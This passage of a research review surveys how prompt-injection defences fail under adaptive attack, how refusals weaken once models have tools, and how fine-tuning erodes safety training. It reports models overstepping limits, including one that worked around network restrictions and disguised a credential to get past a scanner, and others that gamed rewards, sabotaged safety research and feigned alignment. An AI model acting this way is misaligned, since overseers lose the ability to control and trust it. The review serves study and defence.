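AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, however. Their authors wrote them before MetaSecAlign existed, and the attacks don't change when they fail.

### The Attacker Moves Second

An adaptive evaluation gives the attacker knowledge of the defence and a chance to revise failed attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published an adaptive evaluation of twelve defences, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They argue that testing of language-model defences had become worse than testing of image defences a decade earlier, because developers were reusing lists of old attacks or running generic automated attacks with little computing power.

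The difficulty is partly technical. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow a slope, but there is no tiny step from one word to the next. Cheap algorithms beat people at attacking image classifiers, whereas expert people still often beat algorithms at attacking language models. Nasr and colleagues therefore used four kinds of attacker:

- gradient-based attacks, which adapt the image methods to text;
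- reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and its parameters change according to how well they score;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps altering the most promising attempts;
- human testers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

They chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

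| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adding protective text to the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Filtering with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
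| Checking with information hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |

Training the parameters gave no visible advantage over the other approaches. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark. Circuit Breakers failed on every request in a standard set of harmful requests, whereas Che and colleagues' prompt attacks had barely changed the rerouted model's biology score. The two tests measure different things (harmful answers in one, correct exam choices in the other), but a developer who had seen only the biology result would have expected much more protection.

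The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on the benchmark its own developers had used. The attackers also had a great deal of computing power and could try again after each failure, so 96% isn't the chance that a single malicious email will work. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and left the question of how much effort that takes to later work. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented chips. That seems right for a bank, though they accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

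MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this defence still succeeded 76% of the time by searching for a working attack. Full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate to 95%, so most of the success came from persistent searching. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

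Other retests found the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences, succeeding more than half the time against each.

Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of the training-based defences by comparison with image classifiers. Training image classifiers on a fixed or weak set of attacks didn't generalise, but generating new attacks during training did help, at least against the kind of attack used. Data Sentinel gives some reason to doubt that the same method would work for language models, since its developers fine-tuned its detector with a min-max objective and the attackers still got past it. Text attacks lack the kind of limit that image attacks have, so training can explore only part of the possible texts.

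### What the trained models learn to recognise

A model trained on a few styles of attack may learn to recognise those styles. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested this with harmless text on two base models and several defences. Defended models' rejection rate for legitimate tasks rose from below 10% to as much as 90% when the task came late in the prompt, where injected instructions often appear. A single word common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%. These figures are worst cases, but they are hard to explain if the models had learned to judge an instruction's purpose.

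Training against injection can make agents worse at ordinary work, because tools often return instructions that the agent should follow. A policy document might tell the insurance company's assistant to look up a reference number before approving a claim. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way sometimes leave out such steps, and that their answers drift even when nobody is attacking. In their proposed fix, the model first writes practice tasks that can't be finished without following legitimate guidance from a tool. A copy of the model then learns to behave on both clean and attacked versions of a task as the original behaves on the clean one. They report that this greatly reduces successful injections without the loss of usefulness that earlier training caused.

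### Training on an adaptive attacker's output

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a collection of fixed attacks and new ones from an adaptive, automated attacker. The attacker had already learned, through reinforcement learning, to beat Qwen3-4B.

The model got better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of one family of attacks it hadn't trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An evolutionary search run afterwards still succeeded 40.0% of the time. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

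He and colleagues trace this to a lack of variety in the generated attacks, which had collapsed onto two templates. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a different kind of attack, so once one works, it produces many versions of it. The defending model then learns to reject that kind of attack, and an attacker who uses a different kind gets through.

The full results are less bleak than this account suggests. Before the extra training, the evolutionary search had succeeded 57.5% of the time. The average success rate across five families of fixed attacks that He and colleagues had kept out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The training clearly had some effect. However, the two templates that the attacker settled on share their names with two of the five supposedly unseen families. Resistance to those two alone could account for much of the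 fall in the average, which would fit the explanation of narrow coverage.

#### Rewarding variety and checking the user's request

The proposed remedy, RETA, changes both the attacks and what the model learns from them. One language model generates attacks, and another describes the strategy behind each. A judge then scores, from 1 to 5, how well the strategies already on file explain the new one. The attacking model's reward for variety is

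1 − (score − 1)/4,

which gives 0 for a familiar strategy and 1 for one that nothing on file explains. It earns a separate reward for success, because a strange attack that doesn't work would teach the defending model little.

The defending model trains on whole tasks. It gets one reward for not carrying out the planted instruction, another for finishing what the user asked, and a smaller one for reasoning, before each action, about whether that action follows from the user's request. An attacker can't change the request, however they reword the planted instruction, so it gives the model a stable reference for checking its actions.

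He and colleagues tested RETA with six adaptive attacks. The figures below are average percentages, and the last two columns show the share of user tasks the agent completed.

| Model and defence | Adaptive attack success | Fixed attack success | Tasks completed under adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 32.1 | 33.3 | 57.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MetaSecAlign | 12.5 | 3.52 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
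| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.92 | 2.90 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 14.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaSecAlign | 5.00 | 2.67 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RETA | 3.75 | 1.76 | 49.2 | 45.4 |

On Qwen3-4B, RETA is much harder to attack than MetaSecAlign, though it finishes fewer of the user's tasks. The advantage on Llama is small. Each adaptive attack ran on only 40 cases, for a total of 240 results per defence, so 5.00% and 3.75% are 12 and 9 successful attacks. RETA's worst result on either model was 7.50%, against the evolutionary search.

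Both the variety and the reasoning seem to matter. After reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone, the evolutionary search succeeded against Qwen3-4B 50.0% of the time. Training on the varied attacks instead lowered this to 17.5%, and the complete method lowered it to 7.50%. The evidence for the variety reward alone is weaker. He and colleagues trained new defending models on successive batches of attacks and tested them on an unseen family. Without the reward, the attack success rate rose from 20.0% on the first batch to 25.0% on the last, and with it, the rate fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The improvement looks large mainly because the run with the reward started so badly, and the two runs ended five points apart.

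RETA's protection also carried over to other benchmarks with different tools and tasks. On one of them, fixed attacks succeeded 9.10% of the time against RETA, 16.2% against MetaSecAlign and 58.6% against the undefended model.

It is harder to say how RETA would do against attackers like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. MetaSecAlign let through 96% of that paper's attacks but 12.5% of He and colleagues' adaptive ones. The models and test cases differ, and an average over six attacks will always be lower than the result of the best one. But the newer adaptive attacks also succeeded only 32.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B with no defence, about as often as the fixed ones, even though He and colleagues had picked cases that were vulnerable. RETA's 2.92% is therefore better evidence than a fixed benchmark could give, but it comes from fairly weak attacks.

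In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. He and colleagues suggest that this can happen because the security reward depends only on the outcome of the whole task, and nothing checks that each action agrees with the reasoning before it. In other failures, the model discarded information because it came from an outside source, even though the user's task required it. The tests covered only single sessions, so they did not include attacks that plant something in the agent's memory to take effect in a later session.

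### ALICE and the missing adaptive test

ALICE, a defence from 2026, has some of the best figures published for hardening an agent through its parameters. Its developers built pairs of agent runs that differ only in the planted instruction, which is harmful in one and benign in the other. They then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the parameters, to shift the model's internal signals in the harmful run towards those in the benign one. They wanted the agent to carry on with the user's task as if the harmful instruction weren't there.

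*Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* reports that the ALICE defence cut the average attack success rate against Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo from 14.04% to 0.31%, across thirteen attacks and four groups of tasks. With the defence, the agent completed 41.7% of user tasks under attack, compared with 43.9% without it, and ran at the same cost. According to the model card, memo-ozdincer's *ALICE adapters*, task completion when there was no attack fell from 59.9% to 53.6%. The same method kept attack success at or below 0.6% in every test on five other models, including some tests with specially engineered attacks or altered tasks.

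Neither the paper's abstract nor the model card mentions an adaptive attacker. An engineered attack may be harder to resist than a standard one, but it is adaptive only if someone designs it around ALICE or revises it when ALICE blocks it. Testing without adaptive attackers is common. According to *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026), nearly all defences for agents are tested only against the fixed, hand-written attacks that come with benchmarks.

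In published tests, ALICE stops almost all of a varied set of known attacks, on models of several sizes and with a modest loss of usefulness. That would help a company whose attackers copy what they find online. The tests are much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the thirteen attacks already failed about 86% of the time against the undefended model. MetaSecAlign's 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo had also looked nearly as good before Nasr and colleagues began searching for attacks that would beat it. ALICE could still turn out better than its predecessors, because it trains the model's internal signals directly while MetaSecAlign trains its choice of answer, but Circuit Breakers also worked on internal signals and failed completely.

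Ozdincer, Simko and colleagues (2026) report an even lower figure for *ODILE*, a related defence from the same group. It cut attack success on the same benchmark from 14.04% to 0.01%, and the agent completed 59.8% of tasks when there was no attack, almost the same share as before. ODILE makes the model refuse planted instructions instead of steering it past them. The ALICE model card describes a version of ODILE in which the model's ability to finish the user's task under attack had collapsed, and the newer headline figure for task completion covers only tasks without an attack. The ODILE results also come without an adaptive test. The developers have published the adapters for both defences, so independent researchers could run such a test, and attackers can practise on the same files.

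## Chat-trained safety in models that act as agents

ALICE's developers trained it on whole agent runs, which is unusual. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers overwhelmingly train and test refusals on written answers. Companies then connect the model to tools and give it long tasks without changing its parameters. In the notation f(x; p, s), p stays fixed while x and s change, so any loss of protection must come from the new inputs and surroundings.

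### What changes when a model gets tools

The input an agent receives looks different from a chat question. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) presents one situation in two forms. The first is a short description in which the model's company will replace it tomorrow and it could secretly copy itself, followed by the question of whether it would. The second is what an agent might receive: messages from colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about the new version, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. Nobody states the dilemma or asks a question, so the model would have to work out that it faced a choice before any training about that choice could help.

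A chat model does harm by writing something that a person then has to use, whereas an agent can do harm through a tool call. A tool call is a structured command, such as a bank transfer with the approval field filled in, that software may carry out at once. A model that has learnt to apologise and decline hasn't necessarily learnt not to issue such a command.

Small risks also add up over the many steps of an agent's task, as they do when an attacker repeats a request. If each step independently carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one over 1,000 steps is about 63%. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent that meets an obstacle can use what it has learnt to try another approach. The agent also reads text from third parties as it works, which exposes it to prompt injection.

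Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the case so far is preliminary, and that it is an open empirical question whether a model's answers predict its behavior as an agent. Several groups have tried to measure this directly.

### The same request in chat and with tools

The most careful comparison is *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026). They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents, under several conditions. First, the models had no tools and answered in prose. The researchers then added operator instructions that encouraged tool use, but still supplied no tools. Next, they made the relevant tools visible but told the models to reply in prose. Finally, they told the models to carry out the requests. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

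| Model | Chat | Agent instructions only | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
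| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Agent instructions alone made little difference. Refusals fell once the tools were visible, even though the model was told to reply in prose. This conflicted with the operator's instructions, which still required a tool call. When the researchers removed the conflict, visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals, compared with 35% to 88% before.

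The two Qwen models behave almost identically in chat, but one refuses nearly twice as often as the other when told to act. A developer who chose between them on chat results would not have known about this difference.

Perhaps the tools stop the model from registering that a request is harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by reading the model's internal signals just before it produced its first token. They averaged the signals for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the direction from one average to the other:

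r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

A new request's harm score is how far it lies along r. Even when r was calculated from chat alone, a random harmful request presented with tools outscored a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, so the information about harm was still present. But the models generally began to refuse at a considerably higher score with tools than in chat.

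Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. The researchers ran an automated search for text that would break a refusal, with the same limited number of steps in both settings. On requests that Llama-3.1-70B had originally refused both with tools and in chat, the search broke all of its refusals with tools and none in chat. For Gemma-4-31B, it broke 25% with tools and none in chat.

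Some of the gap may come from measurement, because another language model judged the chat answers while a program checked the rest for the relevant tool calls. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so a model that thinks at length before acting might do better. They don't know which stage of training created the gap.

#### How much a chat refusal predicts

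Gupta and colleagues measured how many of the requests that a model refuses in chat lead to an unsafe tool call when tools are available. They tested five open-weight models on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They counted a call as unsafe if it broke any of 20 fixed rules, for example by filling in an approval field with a value that bypasses approval.

The table gives their results in percent. The column for other requests is calculated from their published rates, and the last column covers runs in which the operator's instructions included safety reminders.

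| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, other requests | Unsafe calls, refused in chat, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 | 4 |

For Llama and Gemma, a refusal in chat predicts roughly half the rate of unsafe tool calls, but for Qwen it makes little difference. Command R's low figures have little to do with caution, since it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

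The effect of tools is harder to isolate in this experiment than in the AgentHarm one because the wording also changed. Only the tool versions named particular tools. Safety reminders helped every model, and helped Gemma and Llama a great deal, which suggests that an operator can recover part of the loss without retraining.

Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. Restoring the signal to its chat level reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. They calculated the signal from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Rodríguez and colleagues, who calculated their harm score in much the same way, found that tools shifted the models' signals about as much in random directions as in the harm direction,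 so part of the weakening may be a general effect of a different prompt.

#### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open-weight models at or near the frontier at the start of 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Every model sometimes refused a request in its written answer while also making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the operator's instructions told the model to check authorisation before calling any tool.

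The scoring used the last written answer, after all the tool calls had finished, so in these cases a model could open patient records, see what they contained and then decline to pass them on. That still breaks the rule against opening them, but it is a different failure from refusing an action while carrying it out, and a little less strange.

Changing the wording of the operator's instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested an external layer that blocked forbidden calls. The layer protected the data, but the models attempted such calls as often as they did without it.

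### Fine-tuning for agent tasks

So far the parameters have stayed the same, but companies often also fine-tune a model on demonstrations of agent work, most of which contain nothing risky. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this training in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, presented at the AAAI conference. They fine-tuned three open-weight models for web navigation and for writing code, and two closed models for code only. All five date from 2024. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that the models completed and refused, before and after fine-tuning.

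| Model | Harmful web tasks done | Web refusals | Harmful code tasks done | Code refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 → 64.4 | 26.0 → 6.9 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 20.6 → 54.8 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 60.3 | 2.7 → 11.0 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | not tested | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | not tested | not tested | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

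Hahm and colleagues describe this as misalignment, but some of the models' earlier safety came from incompetence and some from training, and fine-tuning removed both. GLM refused exactly as many harmful web tasks after fine-tuning as before, yet completed far more of them. It also completed three times as many harmless web tasks, so it probably failed at many of the harmful ones earlier because it couldn't work the website. On code, Llama completed 71.8% of harmless tasks both before and after fine-tuning, while its completion of harmful ones rose by almost 23 percentage points and its refusals nearly vanished.

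The proposed remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), makes the agent begin its response with a fixed sentence, typically a promise to help with harmless tasks and decline harmful ones. A language model writes candidate sentences, and a program scores each by how often the agent then refuses harmful tasks and accepts harmless ones. The language model uses the best candidates to write the next round. Across the tested models, PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66.2 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by less than two points. When Llama was made to start with just "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

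PING is a system-level safeguard, so a downloaded copy of the model does not include it. Even with PING, the Llama agent refused only 35.6% of harmful coding tasks, or 39.1% with a separate filter added.

Reinforcement learning for agents can do similar damage. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that training Qwen and Llama models to use a search tool made their queries up to 68.6% less safe. The team restored the original level of safety by penalising the model during training whenever its internal signals moved towards those of harmful searches. This did not reduce accuracy and required no harmful examples.

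#### Safety training given to agents directly

Safety training works better when it takes place on agent tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. The danger in these tasks comes from handling a legitimate request carelessly, so refusing usually isn't the right response. The four models had already been through their developers' safety training, but further safety training made them much safer. The researchers then trained them to be helpful and expected most of the improvement to disappear, but 84% of it remained. The result covers only one benchmark and one kind of danger, but it is evidence against the idea that safety training is always easy to remove.

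It is less certain whether such training carries over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that learn by imitating a safe teacher with models that imitate a teacher who ignores safety. Both kinds of behaviour were about equally easy to learn on the training tasks, but safe behaviour transferred considerably less well to other tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way, so a model can learn to do a new task without learning what to avoid in it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that agents trained to respect limits on their authority also did so in new tasks and adjusted when someone widened that authority. It also found that agents rewarded only for results learnt to break rules when this increased their reward, and that this habit spread to new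 tasks too.

### Reward hacking and safety training on chat prompts

Reward hacking means breaking the rules to earn a higher score, as when a coding model makes a test program exit before it checks anything. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues) reported that a model which learnt such tricks in the company's own training environments went on to misbehave much more broadly. It sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims.

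MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests, but its misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. This is the most direct evidence that chat-trained safety can fail to extend to agentic tasks. The result is also worse than if the training had had no effect, because a developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

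They found three remedies, which were preventing the hacking, using a wider variety of situations in the safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to hack, but no longer seems to learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the three.

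Jose and Stastny reproduced part of the result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat. In runs where the model learnt to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. Its misalignment score rose along with the cheating. This score combined results from simulated conversations and from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. With inoculation prompts, the score stayed close to that of models that had never learnt to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in another replication, so the effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

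The researchers also tried to teach the model the inoculating idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. When questioned, the model expressed this belief, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. These answers were a poor guide to the effect of reinforcement learning, which left the model more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

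None of this tests the finding about safety training on chat prompts, and the evidence for that finding still comes from Anthropic's work. But the finding is consistent with the AgentHarm results, and the remedy of varying the safety training is consistent with the ToolEmu results.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

Laboratory tests of agents are usually short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, then suspended access after the model did things that no test before deployment had caught.

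In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results to go on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have kept it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

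OpenAI responded partly by changing the model's parameters. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Outside the model, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads all of the model's work on a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

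OpenAI had little to gain by inventing failures of its own tests, so the post is good evidence that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss serious behaviour. It doesn't establish how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks ran without trouble. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from the monitor, because OpenAI changed both at once and evaluated the results itself. OpenAI was also judging its own decision when it concluded that limited release followed by correction is the right approach.

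### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how a model will be used. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the scanners that check incoming mail.

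Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection.

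Missing context doesn't explain most of the failures in the agent experiments. The models refused the AgentHarm requests in chat, and their internal signals still distinguished those requests from harmless ones when tools were present. OpenAI's model had an explicit instruction about where to post. It isn't clear that more context would have helped in either case, but training on agent tasks might have, so the evidence on this point favours Cullen.

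With the same parameters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in one setup and under 10% in another. A refusal rate describes a model inside a particular system, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it means little without that context. A high rate in one system is therefore not enough for a developer to certify the model as safe in others.

In the phishing example, an agent with access to a company's files could open the attachment before writing the email and get the missing context. This helps in a legitimate deployment, but an attacker controls what the model sees and can keep the attachment where the model can't open it.

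#### Evidence that an attacker can copy

A July 2026 paper, *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, turns the attacker's advantage into a theorem. Suppose each possible answer a has a value u_B(a) to a legitimate user and u_M(a) to an attacker, both between 0 and 1. A safeguard chooses answers according to some set of probabilities μ. If it has to give legitimate users an average value of at least q, the least help it can give an attacker who receives the same mix of answers is

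Γ(q) = min E_μ[u_M(a)], over all μ with E_μ[u_B(a)] ≥ q.

Take a request to analyse a flaw in a piece of software, and suppose the possible answers have these values:

| Answer | Value to a legitimate tester | Value to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| General advice on protection | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the flaw | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete working attack | 1 | 0.95 |

The best policy for reaching q = 0.7 is always to explain the flaw, which gives the intruder 0.3. Reaching q = 0.85 requires the safeguard to provide explanations and working attacks equally often, which raises the intruder's share to 0.625.

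Asking users who they are and why they want to know doesn't improve the safeguard's worst case if an intruder can give the same replies as a tester. The safeguard then receives the same conversations from both and must give both the same mix of answers, so the intruder gets at least Γ(q). The safeguard could achieve Γ(q) without asking anything, by using the best mix for everyone. If every useful answer also has some malicious use, Γ(q) is above zero whenever q is. A developer then can't offer both useful answers and open access while keeping the help an intruder gets below Γ(q).

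The proof treats the model and all its filters as a single rule for choosing answers, so moving the check from the parameters to a filter makes no difference if the filter reads only the same conversation. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice more precise. The email scanner is useful because it can examine the attachment, and placing it outside the model would not be enough by itself.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Γ(q) could be very small for some tasks, and many real attackers are bad at imitating professionals, so questions and filters may still stop plenty of them. If a request has no legitimate use, the model can refuse it without turning away legitimate users. The theorem also doesn't apply to OpenAI's long-running model, which caused trouble without any attacker.

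The paper's solution is a trusted credential, which must be hard to copy and must predict what the user will do with the answer. At the insurance company, an assessor's login might serve. Anyone can type that they are an assessor, but a stranger can't easily produce the login, so the system can limit customer files to people who have it without relying on the model's judgement. The login would not stop an assessor who meant to sell the files.

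## Safety-trained models after ordinary fine-tuning

The insurance company's claims letters contain nothing dangerous, and the company wants the model to go on refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. But if p₀ is the list of parameters in the safe model, fine-tuning only looks for a change Δ that makes the company's example answers more probable:

min over Δ of Σ −log P(aᵢ | uᵢ; p₀ + Δ),

where uᵢ is a request in the company's data and aᵢ is the answer the company wants. The sum contains no harmful requests and no refusals, so nothing in it penalises a change that makes the model less safe.

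### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a language model to discuss images. They trained for one pass through the data and used Meta's recommended settings for Llama. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5.

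| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

After fine-tuning on harmless datasets, the models still didn't give the worst kind of answer to most harmful requests. Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples raised its rate of such answers to 88.8%. The harmless datasets consistently weakened safeguards against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than most others. Larger gradient steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

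### How much of a safety score is chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment enough times to see how much the results vary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on equal-sized versions of Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each epoch. They did this with five different random seeds, which determine chance factors such as the order of the examples. Together with a control experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and measured the share it fulfilled.

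Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled for both models on both datasets, but the results varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama that differed only in their seed, all trained on Dolly for four epochs, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A single checkpoint also gave different scores when the researchers tested it five times with some randomness in its answers, and the fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. In one example, the same model criticised the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

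A nine-point spread wouldn't overturn the main finding from 2023, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose by 26 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 19 on Dolly. Evidence from smaller differences looks much weaker. Llama-2's rates were 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly, but Qi and colleagues reported no range, and a four-point gap doesn't establish that Alpaca is the more damaging dataset. It is also unclear whether longer training increases harm. The 2023 study found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, whereas Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose or stayed level. The nine-point spread comes from different models and a different test, so it is only a rough guide to the uncertainty in other studies.

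In the control experiment, Llama trained on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did far less damage, and one epoch on its own Dolly answers even made it safer. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from new content or a new style of answer, and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the files they link to don't have the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral put on such models. If these were the pretrained versions, they had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may have come from learning to follow instructions of any kind. The estimates of chance variation would still be useful, but the control experiment would be weaker evidence about how safety training is lost.

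The same researchers got the opposite result with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning on either dataset. OpenAI's training log contained a reference to a safety evaluation, so the company had probably added its own protections. These may not cover every use. Hahm and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed more harmful coding tasks after fine-tuning for agent work.

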